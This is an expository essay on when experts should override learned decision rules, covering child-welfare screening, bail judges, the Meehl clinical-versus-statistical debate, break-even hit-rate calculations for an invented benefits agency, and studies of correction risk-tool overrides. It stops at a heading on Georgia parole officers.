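# Expert overrides of learned decision rules: designing, governing and checking them

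## What an expert override of a learned rule is

An expert override is a decision by a qualified person to depart, in one case, from what a rule recommends or has already decided. The rule stays in force for later cases. Courts, prisons, child-protection services, hospitals, retailers and employers make some of their decisions using rules that experts can override. They adopt a rule because it treats like cases alike, or because statistical rules have a long record of predicting better than unaided experts. They allow overrides because any rule will give bad results in some cases.

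The rule is often learned, which means analysts have fitted it to past cases. It turns the recorded facts of a new case into a score, a recommendation or a decision.

### From recorded facts to a decision

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that illustrates the steps. Call workers hear allegations of child neglect or mistreatment and decide whether to "screen in" each call (send it for investigation). The county holds hundreds of data elements on the people involved, including criminal history and earlier contacts with child welfare, and workers struggle to use so much data systematically. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that condenses the data into one number.

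The tool uses two statistical models. For each child on the call, one estimates the probability that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the probability of another call about the child. The tool converts each probability into a whole-number score from 1 to 20, each covering a twentieth of the cases, and shows the worker the highest score that any child on the call receives from either model. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in".

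The worker, who has also heard the call, can accept that label or, with a supervisor's approval, depart from it. The label is therefore a recommendation, despite its name. Scores below 18 carry no label. It is less clear what would count as an override there, because the worker has a number to weigh but no recommendation to reject. The county does not expect workers to follow the score in every case, because the decision depends on resources, recent investigations and what the caller said, as well as on the risk that the score measures.

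Setting the threshold for a decision is a value judgment, though it is easy to mistake for part of the statistics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, point out that a model's raw output is a probability, such as a 65% chance that an arrested person will reoffend. Somebody has to decide whether high risk starts at 65%, 45% or 20%. A lower threshold flags more people who would not have reoffended, and a higher one misses more people who do. Data can't settle which error is worse. Some overrides are really disagreements with the threshold. A reviewer who finds it too harsh may depart from the rule repeatedly without knowing anything special about any of the cases.

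### Learned rules and expert-set rules

An expert-set rule is a rule written by people with authority or expertise, such as a clinical guideline or an eligibility condition. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives an example from New Hampshire, where a defendant may be ineligible for release before trial if the arrest was for murder or for an alleged violation of a domestic violence protective order. Such a rule applies because someone entitled to write it did so, regardless of what a model of past cases would have predicted about the defendant.

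A learned rule gets its content from past cases. In machine learning, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise it, training means fitting many versions of a formula to past data and keeping the one with the smallest prediction error. Most risk instruments that criminal justice agencies use rely on older, simpler statistical techniques, in which a researcher fixes the form of the formula in advance. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial instrument, combines nine factors. Its weights seem to come from a standard regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that officials can add them up easily. It is still a learned rule, because its weights come from past cases.

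Real systems mix the two. In Allegheny County the score is learned, but people set the threshold at 18 and added a requirement for a supervisor's approval. An expert who departs from a "mandatory screen-in" may therefore be disputing either the risk estimate or the policy about what to do at that level of risk, and the record will look the same either way.

### What an override leaves unchanged

An override decides one case without changing the rule. If the county raised its threshold from 18 to 19, it would be changing the rule, and every later call with a top placement score of 18 would lose its label. The two are easy to confuse when overrides are frequent. If reviewers override a rule in nearly every case of a certain type, they have in effect replaced it for that type, but the replacement is unwritten and a new reviewer would not know about it.

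Switching the system off also differs from an override, because it removes the rule from all cases at once. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the two powers. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". Another point covers halting the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

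An appeal starts with the person affected. Someone who has lost a benefit can challenge the decision whoever made it, even if a reviewer has already overridden the rule. An appeal and an override may both turn a refusal into a grant, but if an organisation counts them together, the total will be hard to interpret because it depends on both the experts' judgement and the applicants' persistence.

### Three ways to combine a person and a machine

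Overriding is only one way to divide work between a person and a learned rule. In their March 2026 survey, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues sort these divisions into three types and illustrate each with a dermatologist who checks skin images for melanoma.

In human oversight, the machine produces an output for every image, and the dermatologist agrees or disagrees with it. The survey describes this arrangement as the simplest and most widely used, and it is the one in which overrides occur.

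In learning to abstain, a routing function assigns each image to either the machine or the dermatologist, and only the one assigned makes a prediction. Passing a case to a person in this way is usually called deferral. A deferred case contains no override, because the machine has produced no output for the dermatologist to depart from. Deferral is appealing because people are slow and cannot check every image, so it reserves their time for the images where they are likely to improve the prediction.

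In learning together, the machine presents a hypothesis and the grounds for it, for instance by highlighting a region of the image. The dermatologist confirms or corrects the reasoning, and the system adjusts to the correction. A correction made for one patient can therefore alter what the machine does for the next, which makes overriding the rule harder to distinguish from changing it.

Punzi and colleagues write the overseer's choice as a function. Let x stand for the recorded facts of a case, y for the machine's output, and z for the expertise that only the person has. The function, which they call ρ (the Greek letter rho), takes all three and returns 0 or 1:

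ρ(x, y, z) = 0 if the person accepts y

ρ(x, y, z) = 1 if the person rejects y and makes the prediction instead

The overseer considers the case, the machine's answer and whatever else he or she knows, and then either accepts the answer or replaces it. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, but with more options the overseer must also choose a replacement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a pretrial setting in which judges could impose a signature bond (release on a promise to return), a small cash bond or a large one. A judge there who rejects a recommended small cash bond still has to choose between the milder signature bond and the harsher large cash bond.

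The input z separates an override from a deferral. The routing function in learning to abstain takes only x. Its designers may have trained it on the dermatologist's past successes and failures, but unlike the overseer's function, it cannot use something that the dermatologist alone has noticed about this patient. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the survey, starts with a function that has a fourth input, the machine itself, and then drops that input on the grounds that people often have no access to the machine or take no account of it. Dropping it simplifies the notation but makes the definition less realistic. A reviewer who knows which facts go into the score can tell whether a worrying fact is already included, and one who doesn't may count it twice.

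The function does not determine whether a rejection is correct. To assess that, the survey uses total loss, which combines the machine's errors on the cases it decides with the person's errors on the rest. A rejection therefore helps only where the person errs less than the machine would have on those cases. An expert's overrides can improve the results even if the expert is worse than the machine on average, or harm them even if the expert is better, depending on which cases the expert takes over.

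### Private information, selective labels and automation bias

The best reason for an expert to depart from a rule is private information, meaning facts about the case that the expert has and the rule does not use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a judge who notices a defendant's gang tattoo, which is not in the recorded data. In their notation, the machine predicts from the recorded facts X alone, while the judge predicts from X, the unrecorded facts U, and noise ε. The noise covers cues such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, which affect the judge's prediction but carry little or no information about the outcome. The judge receives U and ε together, and they may feel much the same. The central difficulty with overrides is that the access that lets experts catch a rule's mistakes also exposes them to irrelevant impressions.

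Good departures are harder to tell from bad ones because many cases never reveal the right answer. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge has released that defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a "label" being the recorded outcome from which a model learns.

The problem distorts the rule as well as the checking of it. The designers of a rule want to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome Y given the recorded facts X. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains, their data let them estimate only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 is the human decision that makes the outcome visible. Here, that is the probability among people with those facts whom a judge chose to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain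 that when judges act on private information, designers can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record. If the tattoo led a judge to jail one of two otherwise identical defendants, the released one is a poor stand-in for the other. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, identifies the same problem in evaluation, where the data come from the decision process that the evaluator hopes to improve.

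Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system raised no flag, and commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

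Those are startling drops, but the product was a simulation, and the size of the effect probably depends a good deal on the set-up. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, found that incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students. People can also develop the opposite habit of ignoring a tool's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call algorithm aversion. They note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find the correct answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do.

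### An invented benefits agency

An invented public agency receives 10,000 applications for a benefit each year. A learned rule turns the recorded facts of each application into a decision to grant or refuse the benefit, and it is right in 85% of cases. The agency employs 20 reviewers who can override the rule. Over the year they override 800 refusals, and those applicants receive the benefit.

The 85% is an assumption. A real agency would struggle to calculate such a figure from its own files, because when a refused applicant goes away, the files usually don't show whether the refusal was a mistake. The number of overrides alone also can't show whether the reviewers do any good, because that depends on how many of the 800 refusals were wrong and how much worse it is to turn away someone who qualifies than to pay someone who does not.

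## Deciding whether to allow overrides

The best-known argument for letting experts depart from a rule comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts with formulas. Meehl imagined a sociologist predicting whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. An equation that uses facts such as the professor's age and academic field gives a probability of 90%. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible sociologist would abandon the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the sample.

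The example is persuasive because the doctor's fact is unusually strong evidence. It is private information, anyone can check it, and it settles the question almost regardless of anything else about the professor. Much of the evidence that leads experts to override a rule is weaker, such as a reviewer's impression that an applicant is evasive.

In 1989 Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, warned that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. They thought experts who overrode more sparingly might beat the formula, but nobody had studied this adequately. Whether to allow overrides depends on how often real exceptions occur, how often experts see exceptions that aren't there, and how many wrong corrections an organisation should accept for each right one.

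### Experts against formulas

Meehl called a prediction clinical when an expert combines the facts of a case mentally, and statistical (or actuarial) when a formula combines them. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's conclusion. Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the selection was, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. He was cautious about generalising because nearly all the studies predicted reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and often little was known about the experts' skill.

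One of those studies covered 1,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. The researcher, Burgess, made predictions by counting how many of 21 recorded factors favoured success. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. The psychiatrists could also leave out cases they considered doubtful, which the count could not, so the comparison probably made them look more accurate than they were.

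*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the later studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In a later preface to his book, Meehl put the experts' share at no more than 5% of 136 studies. The two were similarly accurate in many of the remaining studies. Formulas kept their advantage regardless of the experts' experience, and experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, his early conclusion "has stood up extremely well".

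A formula can predict better than an expert who is looking at the same facts. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) explains this by splitting an expert's judgement into three parts. The first is random, since the same expert will judge the same facts differently on different occasions. The second can be reproduced by a weighted sum of the facts. The third is consistent but does not fit a weighted sum, and presumably reflects intuition or a sense of how the facts combine. Researchers have repeatedly found that only the weighted-sum part is correlated with what happens, and a formula keeps only that part. If the expert has no extra facts, an override can come only from the other two parts or from a disagreement about the weights.

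Experts often have facts that the formula lacks, though, and Meehl's original ground rule was that both should predict from the same data. Dawes and colleagues note that many studies broke this rule by giving the experts more information, and the formula usually still predicted better. In Pennsylvania, parole interviewers had the prisoner's file and had met the prisoner. About a quarter of the people released failed on parole within a year, and the interviewers' ratings correlated at most 0.06 with the outcomes. A model using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22, which is still very modest. The selective labels problem weakens this comparison somewhat, because the follow-up covered only prisoners whom the board had released. The interviewers may have been good at spotting the worst risks among the 15% whom the board kept in prison.

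Where experts predicted better than formulas, mostly in medicine, they had usually examined the patient. In one study, a specialist who had taken a history and physically examined the patient predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care. Its successor, APACHE-III, later outperformed this kind of judgement at predicting survival. Dawes and colleagues suggest that once researchers know what the expert is noticing, they can often add it to the formula. That works for signs that many patients show, but it does not work well for facts like a broken leg, because analysts can't estimate the weight of a fact that appears in none of their cases. Each such fact is rare, but there are many kinds, so together they could be fairly common.

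Most of this research compares an expert alone with a formula alone, so it can't show whether overrides help. That depends on the cases the expert takes over. Dawes and colleagues found only a few experiments in which people saw a formula's output and could change it, and in those, people using the formula did worse than the formula alone. In one, Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis using personality test results, and their diagnoses were still less valid than the rule's. In another, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to pick winners of a baseball award and told them about a rule that was right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew less, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have done better if they had always followed it.

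A broken leg was unlikely to turn up in those experiments, because the diagnosticians worked from the same test results as the rule. A study by Melton, which Meehl reviewed, comes closer to a real override. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students after interviewing each of them for 45 minutes or more. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. But according to Pollock's notes, the weaker counsellors did as well as the best ones once they could use the formula's table. Seeing a formula seems to improve experts' predictions more than their changes improve the formula's. Dawes and colleagues regret that so few settings had been studied, and field studies of real overrides offer a more direct test.

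### The break-even hit rate

When a decision has only two possible results, an override flips it. A wrong refusal becomes a correct grant, and a correct refusal becomes a wrong grant. Let r be the override rate and q the hit rate of overrides, meaning the share of overridden cases in which the rule was wrong. Overrides then correct a share rq of all cases and spoil a share r(1 − q), so

change in accuracy = rq − r(1 − q) = r(2q − 1)

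This is positive only if q is greater than one half. The override rate r affects how much good or harm the overrides do, but not which one they do.

At the invented benefits agency, reviewers overturn 800 refusals among 10,000 applications, so r is 8%. The table shows the results at three hit rates.

| Overrides | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
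| None | 0 | 0 | 85.0% |
| 800, hit rate 15% | 120 | 680 | 79.4% |
| 800, hit rate 40% | 320 | 480 | 83.4% |
| 800, hit rate 60% | 480 | 320 | 86.6% |

Showing that experts beat chance at finding the rule's mistakes does not show that their overrides help. If the rule's refusals are wrong as often as its decisions in general, reviewers who picked refusals at random would have a hit rate of 15%. Reviewers with a hit rate of 40% do far better, and they could point to 320 people who received a benefit they were entitled to. But the agency still makes 160 more wrong decisions a year than it would with no overrides.

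Breaking even also gets harder as the rule improves. If the rule were right in 95% of cases, reviewers who overrode it at random would be right 5% of the time. They would need to be right 50% of the time, ten times as often, to break even.

So far the calculation has treated the two kinds of error as equally bad. Many people would say that it is worse to turn away someone who qualifies than to pay someone who doesn't. Let C_R be the cost of a wrongful refusal and C_G the cost of a wrongful grant. Overturning a refusal saves C_R with probability q and adds C_G with probability 1 − q, so it is worth doing on average when

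q × C_R > (1 − q) × C_G, or equivalently q > C_G / (C_R + C_G)

The right-hand side is the break-even hit rate. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful grant, the break-even rate is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. The reviewers with a hit rate of 40% now reduce total harm, even though accuracy still falls to 83.4%. Counting the harm of one wrongful grant as 1, they prevent 320 × 3 = 960 and add 480, for a net reduction of 480. Random overrides would still increase total harm, preventing 360 and adding 680. For overrides that turn a grant into a refusal, the two harms swap places in the formula and the break-even hit rate rises to 75%.

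Reviewers' time costs something too. If k is the cost of staff time for each override, including the time spent on cases that reviewers read and leave alone, then the condition for overturning a refusal becomes

q > (C_G + k) / (C_R + C_G)

If k is half the cost of a wrongful grant, the break-even hit rate rises from 25% to 37.5%, only slightly below the reviewers' 40%.

Leaving staff time aside, the break-even hit rate is also the threshold the agency should have built into its rule. Suppose the rule estimates the probability that an applicant qualifies. If a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong grant, the agency should grant the benefit whenever that probability is above 25%. If it has set the threshold there and the estimates are sound, no refusal has more than a 25% chance of being wrong on the recorded facts, so a reviewer can beat the break-even rate only by knowing something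 that isn't in the record. If the agency has instead set the threshold at 50%, a reviewer could beat the break-even rate without any extra information by granting benefits to applicants whom the model puts at between 25% and 50%. Those overrides would help, but lowering the threshold would be better because it would reach every applicant in the same position.

An average hit rate can also combine helpful overrides with harmful ones. Suppose that 400 of the agency's overrides rest on documents the rule never used and have a hit rate of 60%, while the other 400 rest on impressions and have a hit rate of 20%. The average is 40%, so the overrides as a whole do harm if both kinds of error are equally bad. If the reviewers made only the first 400, accuracy would rise to 85.8%. Meehl and his co-authors had roughly this in mind in 1989 when they suggested that experts might do better by overriding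 less. A disappointing average is therefore not by itself a reason to ban overrides, but an agency would have to estimate q for different kinds of override to learn whether some of them help, and its records may not allow that.

### Purposes that the rule misses

The calculation assumes that each case has a right answer and that the agency knows what would count as one. Some of the oldest arguments for individual judgement give reasons to doubt this. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general and that some cases cannot be decided well in general terms. He used the term equity for correcting the law in such a case by deciding it as the lawmaker would have if he had known about it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave a more precise account in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule generalises from some purpose, and it will cover too much or too little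 for that purpose. For example, a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent annoyance will turn away well-behaved dogs and still admit people who annoy other customers.

Suppose the benefits agency must require twelve months of continuous residence, and an applicant spent three of those months in a hospital abroad. Refusing the applicant is correct under that condition, so an override would count as a miss in the table above, even if everyone who wrote the condition would have wanted the applicant to be paid.

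Schauer also explained why officials might follow a rule anyway. If they depart from it whenever it seems not to serve its purpose, they are applying the purpose directly and treating the rule as advice. That might be fine if they judged purposes well, but people often adopt rules because they doubt that officials do, or because they want to know in advance what officials will do. In return, they accept some bad results in single cases. Under Aristotle's test, each of the agency's 20 reviewers has to guess what the lawmaker would have said about the hospital stay, and they are unlikely to guess the same thing.

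Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this noise, which their book *Noise* (2021) defines as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. The book describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected any two quotes to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Some people are consistently stricter than others, some react differently to particular features of a case, and the same person may decide differently on another day.

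Overrides reintroduce this variation between reviewers. Suppose each of the agency's reviewers handles 500 applications assigned at random. On average each overturns 40 refusals, but one might overturn 10 and another 70. An applicant's chance of benefiting from an override would then be 2% with the first reviewer and 14% with the second, for reasons unrelated to the application. Both reviewers could have the same hit rate, in which case the break-even test would not detect the unfairness.

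A learned rule treats identical records identically, but it can also be wrong about the same sort of person every time. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a popular hiring algorithm that underestimates one candidate. Because many employers use the algorithm, that candidate may be rejected repeatedly. Human recruiters make different mistakes, so one of them may see the candidate's merits. This is a good argument for variety among employers. It has less force for a benefits agency, because a refused applicant usually can't apply to another agency, so variation between reviewers just makes the outcome a matter of luck.

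### Aims the rule leaves out

A learned rule usually predicts one thing, while the decision may serve several aims, as decisions at the Allegheny County hotline do. For example, a benefits reviewer might want to approve a doubtful claim because a refusal would leave children in an unheated home. The rule estimates only whether the applicant qualifies, not the consequences of a refusal.

If hardship matters, however, it matters for every applicant, including those whose reviewer did not think to ask about it. Dawes tested a version of this point while serving on the committee that chose psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. He had found that a simple formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants whom the committee considered and later rejected, without screening out anyone it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who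 had passed this screening, but he secretly included some who had failed it and seemed to have a particular strength that grades and test scores did not reflect. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have any chance of admission. Dawes and colleagues explain that for every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was another above it with a comparable strength, and the committee had no fair reason to prefer the applicant with the lower score.

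The Oregon test showed that the committee would not have admitted these applicants, not that they would have failed the course. The argument is also strongest when places are limited, because an exception for one person then pushes out another. Approving one doubtful benefit claim doesn't displace anybody, but it still leaves other families in equally cold homes without the money. The obvious remedy is to make hardship part of the rule. An agency may resist this because it would have to state how much hardship makes up for how much doubt. If it leaves the matter to reviewers instead, they make the same trade-off without anyone having approved it.

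### The claim to be heard

People may also object to being judged by a rule, however accurate, if nobody considers their individual circumstances. Cen and Raghavan develop this objection into a proposed right to be an exception. They argue that every data-driven rule fails for some people through no fault of their own, and that nobody can list those people in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. They conclude that a decision-maker should not presume that the rule suits a particular person, and should check more carefully the more harm a mistake would do. A cursory check is enough for trivial decisions. When the potential harm is high, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception and impose the harm only when sufficiently confident otherwise.

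They base the right on dignity, and specifically on the idea that respecting people means recognising what is particular to each of them. American law already contains something similar for the gravest decisions. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected automatic death sentences and required courts to consider "the character and record of the individual offender" as well as the circumstances of the crime. For prison sentences, consistency was an acceptable reason to deny individual consideration, and legislatures introduced mandatory minimums to make punishment fairer and more predictable.

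The right does not guarantee a favourable result, and a person can invoke it without proving that the rule made a mistake. It is less clear that the right requires overrides. Cen and Raghavan list several causes of exceptions: the training data contain too few people of a certain type, the model is too simple, the population has changed, or a relevant fact is missing. A reviewer who talks to the applicant may well discover a missing fact, but is much less likely to notice that the model is too simple or out of date. Those faults affect whole groups of people, so the agency would do better to fix the rule.

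Meehl had little patience with the complaint that formulas dehumanise people. In a 1986 paper that Pollock quotes, he argued that using a less accurate method to forecast something important about a person is unethical, even if it feels warmer to the forecaster. The Oregon psychologists tried to show applicants respect by publishing their formula with the chances of admission at each score, so that people with no prospect of a place could avoid the fee and the disappointment. Publishing a formula lets applicants see where they stand, but it gives them no chance to report an unusual, decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

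Listening to applicants may also make decisions less accurate, since Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when they had interview data. If the two kinds of error are equally bad and the hit rate is 40%, letting reviewers act freely on what applicants tell them means 160 more wrong decisions a year. Some people would accept those errors so that a person listens before the state refuses help. But the agency could listen to every applicant and still allow reviewers to overturn a refusal only because of a fact that a colleague could check.

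## What field studies of overrides have found

Researchers have studied real overrides in bail courts, prisons, parole offices, a child-welfare hotline and several kinds of business. In most of these places, overrides seem to have made results worse on average. There are exceptions, and some of the least favourable studies still found a minority of people, or a type of case, for which overrides helped. None of the researchers could observe what would have happened in a case if the expert had made the other choice. They dealt with this gap in different ways, some much more convincing than others.

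### Bail judges in an American city

Probably the most informative study is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges decide who goes free before trial, and the law allows them to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime.

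For each defendant, the judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for each of these risks. The tool adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommends detention if the score for a new arrest is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, often with regular check-ins. The judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, overriding 18% overall.

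A judge may reject a recommendation out of general strictness or leniency, or because of a disagreement about which defendants are riskiest. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure only the effect of disagreements about risk, so they compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. For each judge they calculated

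difference = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

where the misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order gets a difference of zero. A positive difference means that the judge released riskier people than the tool would have.

The tool's misconduct rate is hard to calculate because some of the people it would have released were in jail (the selective labels problem). Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's shift system, which assigns cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everybody with a low score, the misconduct rate among that judge's low-scoring defendants would be a good estimate for all low-scoring defendants, including those other judges jailed.

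Where no judge is that lenient, the researchers extrapolate from the trend across judges. Suppose, with invented figures, that one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and 12% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and 13% do. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. Angelova and colleagues fitted such a line to all 62 judges, and repeated the exercise for a range of cut-off scores. Without the random assignment of defendants to judges, they calculate, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the tool.

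On average, the judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's would have been, a substantial difference given the average misconduct rate of 15.9%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues give the same two percentages in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. This claim is less certain because it depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released, only slightly below the 15.9% among those the judges did release. The standard error of the 14.7% is one percentage point, and a conventional margin of error around the 69% runs from about 41% to 97%. Even if releasing everyone lowered the rate of misconduct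 among released defendants, it would increase the total. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with nearly 15 in 100 if all of them had been released.

The main result is more robust. A simple count of misconduct would be unfair to judges who cared more about violent crime than about missed hearings, but 91% of the judges still did worse than the tool when Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. They also repeated the analysis by defendants' race, age, education and seriousness of charge, and at least 74% of the judges did worse in every group. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would have done better than about 95% of the judges.

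### The judges who did better than the tool

With 62 judges, a few might beat the tool by luck. To check this, Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how the judge would compare with the tool. Judges predicted to be one percentage point worse than the tool were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half, so most of the difference between judges seems to last.

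They then divided the judges into a low-skill group, who each had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the tool, and a high-skill group containing everyone else. The "high-skill" label is generous, because that group could include judges who were probably worse than the tool. Even so, its misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the tool's on average, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher.

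The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this result is barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested several other traits.

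The groups did differ in their use of private information. Angelova and colleagues trained models to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts that the tool also had. The two models would have produced almost the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than the tool's. High-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them and low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so both groups were apparently adding something that the tool lacked.

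Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release defendants whose reports showed that they had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, both of which predict misconduct. In a survey, the low-skill judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the high-skill judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

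Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate barely changed.

The finding that 90% of judges did badly may not generalize to other experts. Judges in this city usually decide from the written report before the hearing, which takes less than five minutes, so the study mostly tests how well they use a page of extra facts. A doctor who has examined a patient probably has much better private information.

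The better judges may also owe some of their success to the release conditions they set. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. If those measures prevent misconduct, the comparison overstates the judges' skill in choosing whom to release.

Evidence from another court is less favourable to the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk tool with judges, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly harsh and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who analysed the trial, also found that the tool alone would have misclassified more defendants than unaided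 judges did, apparently because it recommended cash bail too often.

The trial can't show directly whether the overrides helped, because it tested the effect of giving judges a recommendation and did not require anyone to follow it. Judges can match a weak rule more easily than an accurate one, so overrides by equally skilled judges might be harmful in a city with an accurate tool and helpful in a city with a poor one.

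### Risk levels in prisons and probation

In corrections, an override usually moves a person up or down a risk level, and researchers check whether the new level predicts reoffending better than the old one. They usually measure this with the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots correct alarms against false alarms at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended was rated a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

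*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight risk tools for adult and young offenders. In the studies that analysed overridden offenders separately, the AUC was 0.674 (95% CI 0.638 to 0.711) before the override and 0.593 (95% CI 0.540 to 0.646) after it. The confidence intervals overlap only slightly. Out of 1,000 pairs of one offender who reoffended and one who did not, the tool would have ranked about 674 correctly and the adjusted levels about 593. Guessing would have got 500 right, so the overrides removed nearly half of the tool's advantage over chance.

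A low AUC among overridden people does not prove that the overrides were wrong, because it measures only how well the new levels rank those people against each other. Suppose that assessors correctly notice that a tool has underrated a group of people, and they move all of them to the top level. Everyone in the group now has the same level, so the AUC within it falls to 0.5, even though the assessors were right to rank them above everybody else.

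A comparison across a whole caseload avoids much of this problem. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, used the files of 40,539 people in Ontario. They too found that risk levels generally predicted reoffending less well after overrides than before. Wormith had a financial interest in such tools because he received royalties from a related one, but the wider review had similar findings.

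Assessors in Ontario overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the person's risk level. Roughly 5,900 people were moved up and fewer than 400 were moved down. Orton and colleagues mention that a person who scores as high risk may be physically incapacitated, which is a good reason to lower their level and very close to Meehl's broken leg example. Worry about blame may explain why assessors so rarely lowered anyone's level. If someone whose level they lowered commits a serious crime, people will ask why, but a harmless person whose level they raised is unlikely to attract attention.

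All these figures can also make a correct override look like a mistake. A higher risk level often brings closer supervision or more treatment, and if that help works, a person whom an assessor rightly moved up may stay out of trouble.

### Parole officers in Georgia

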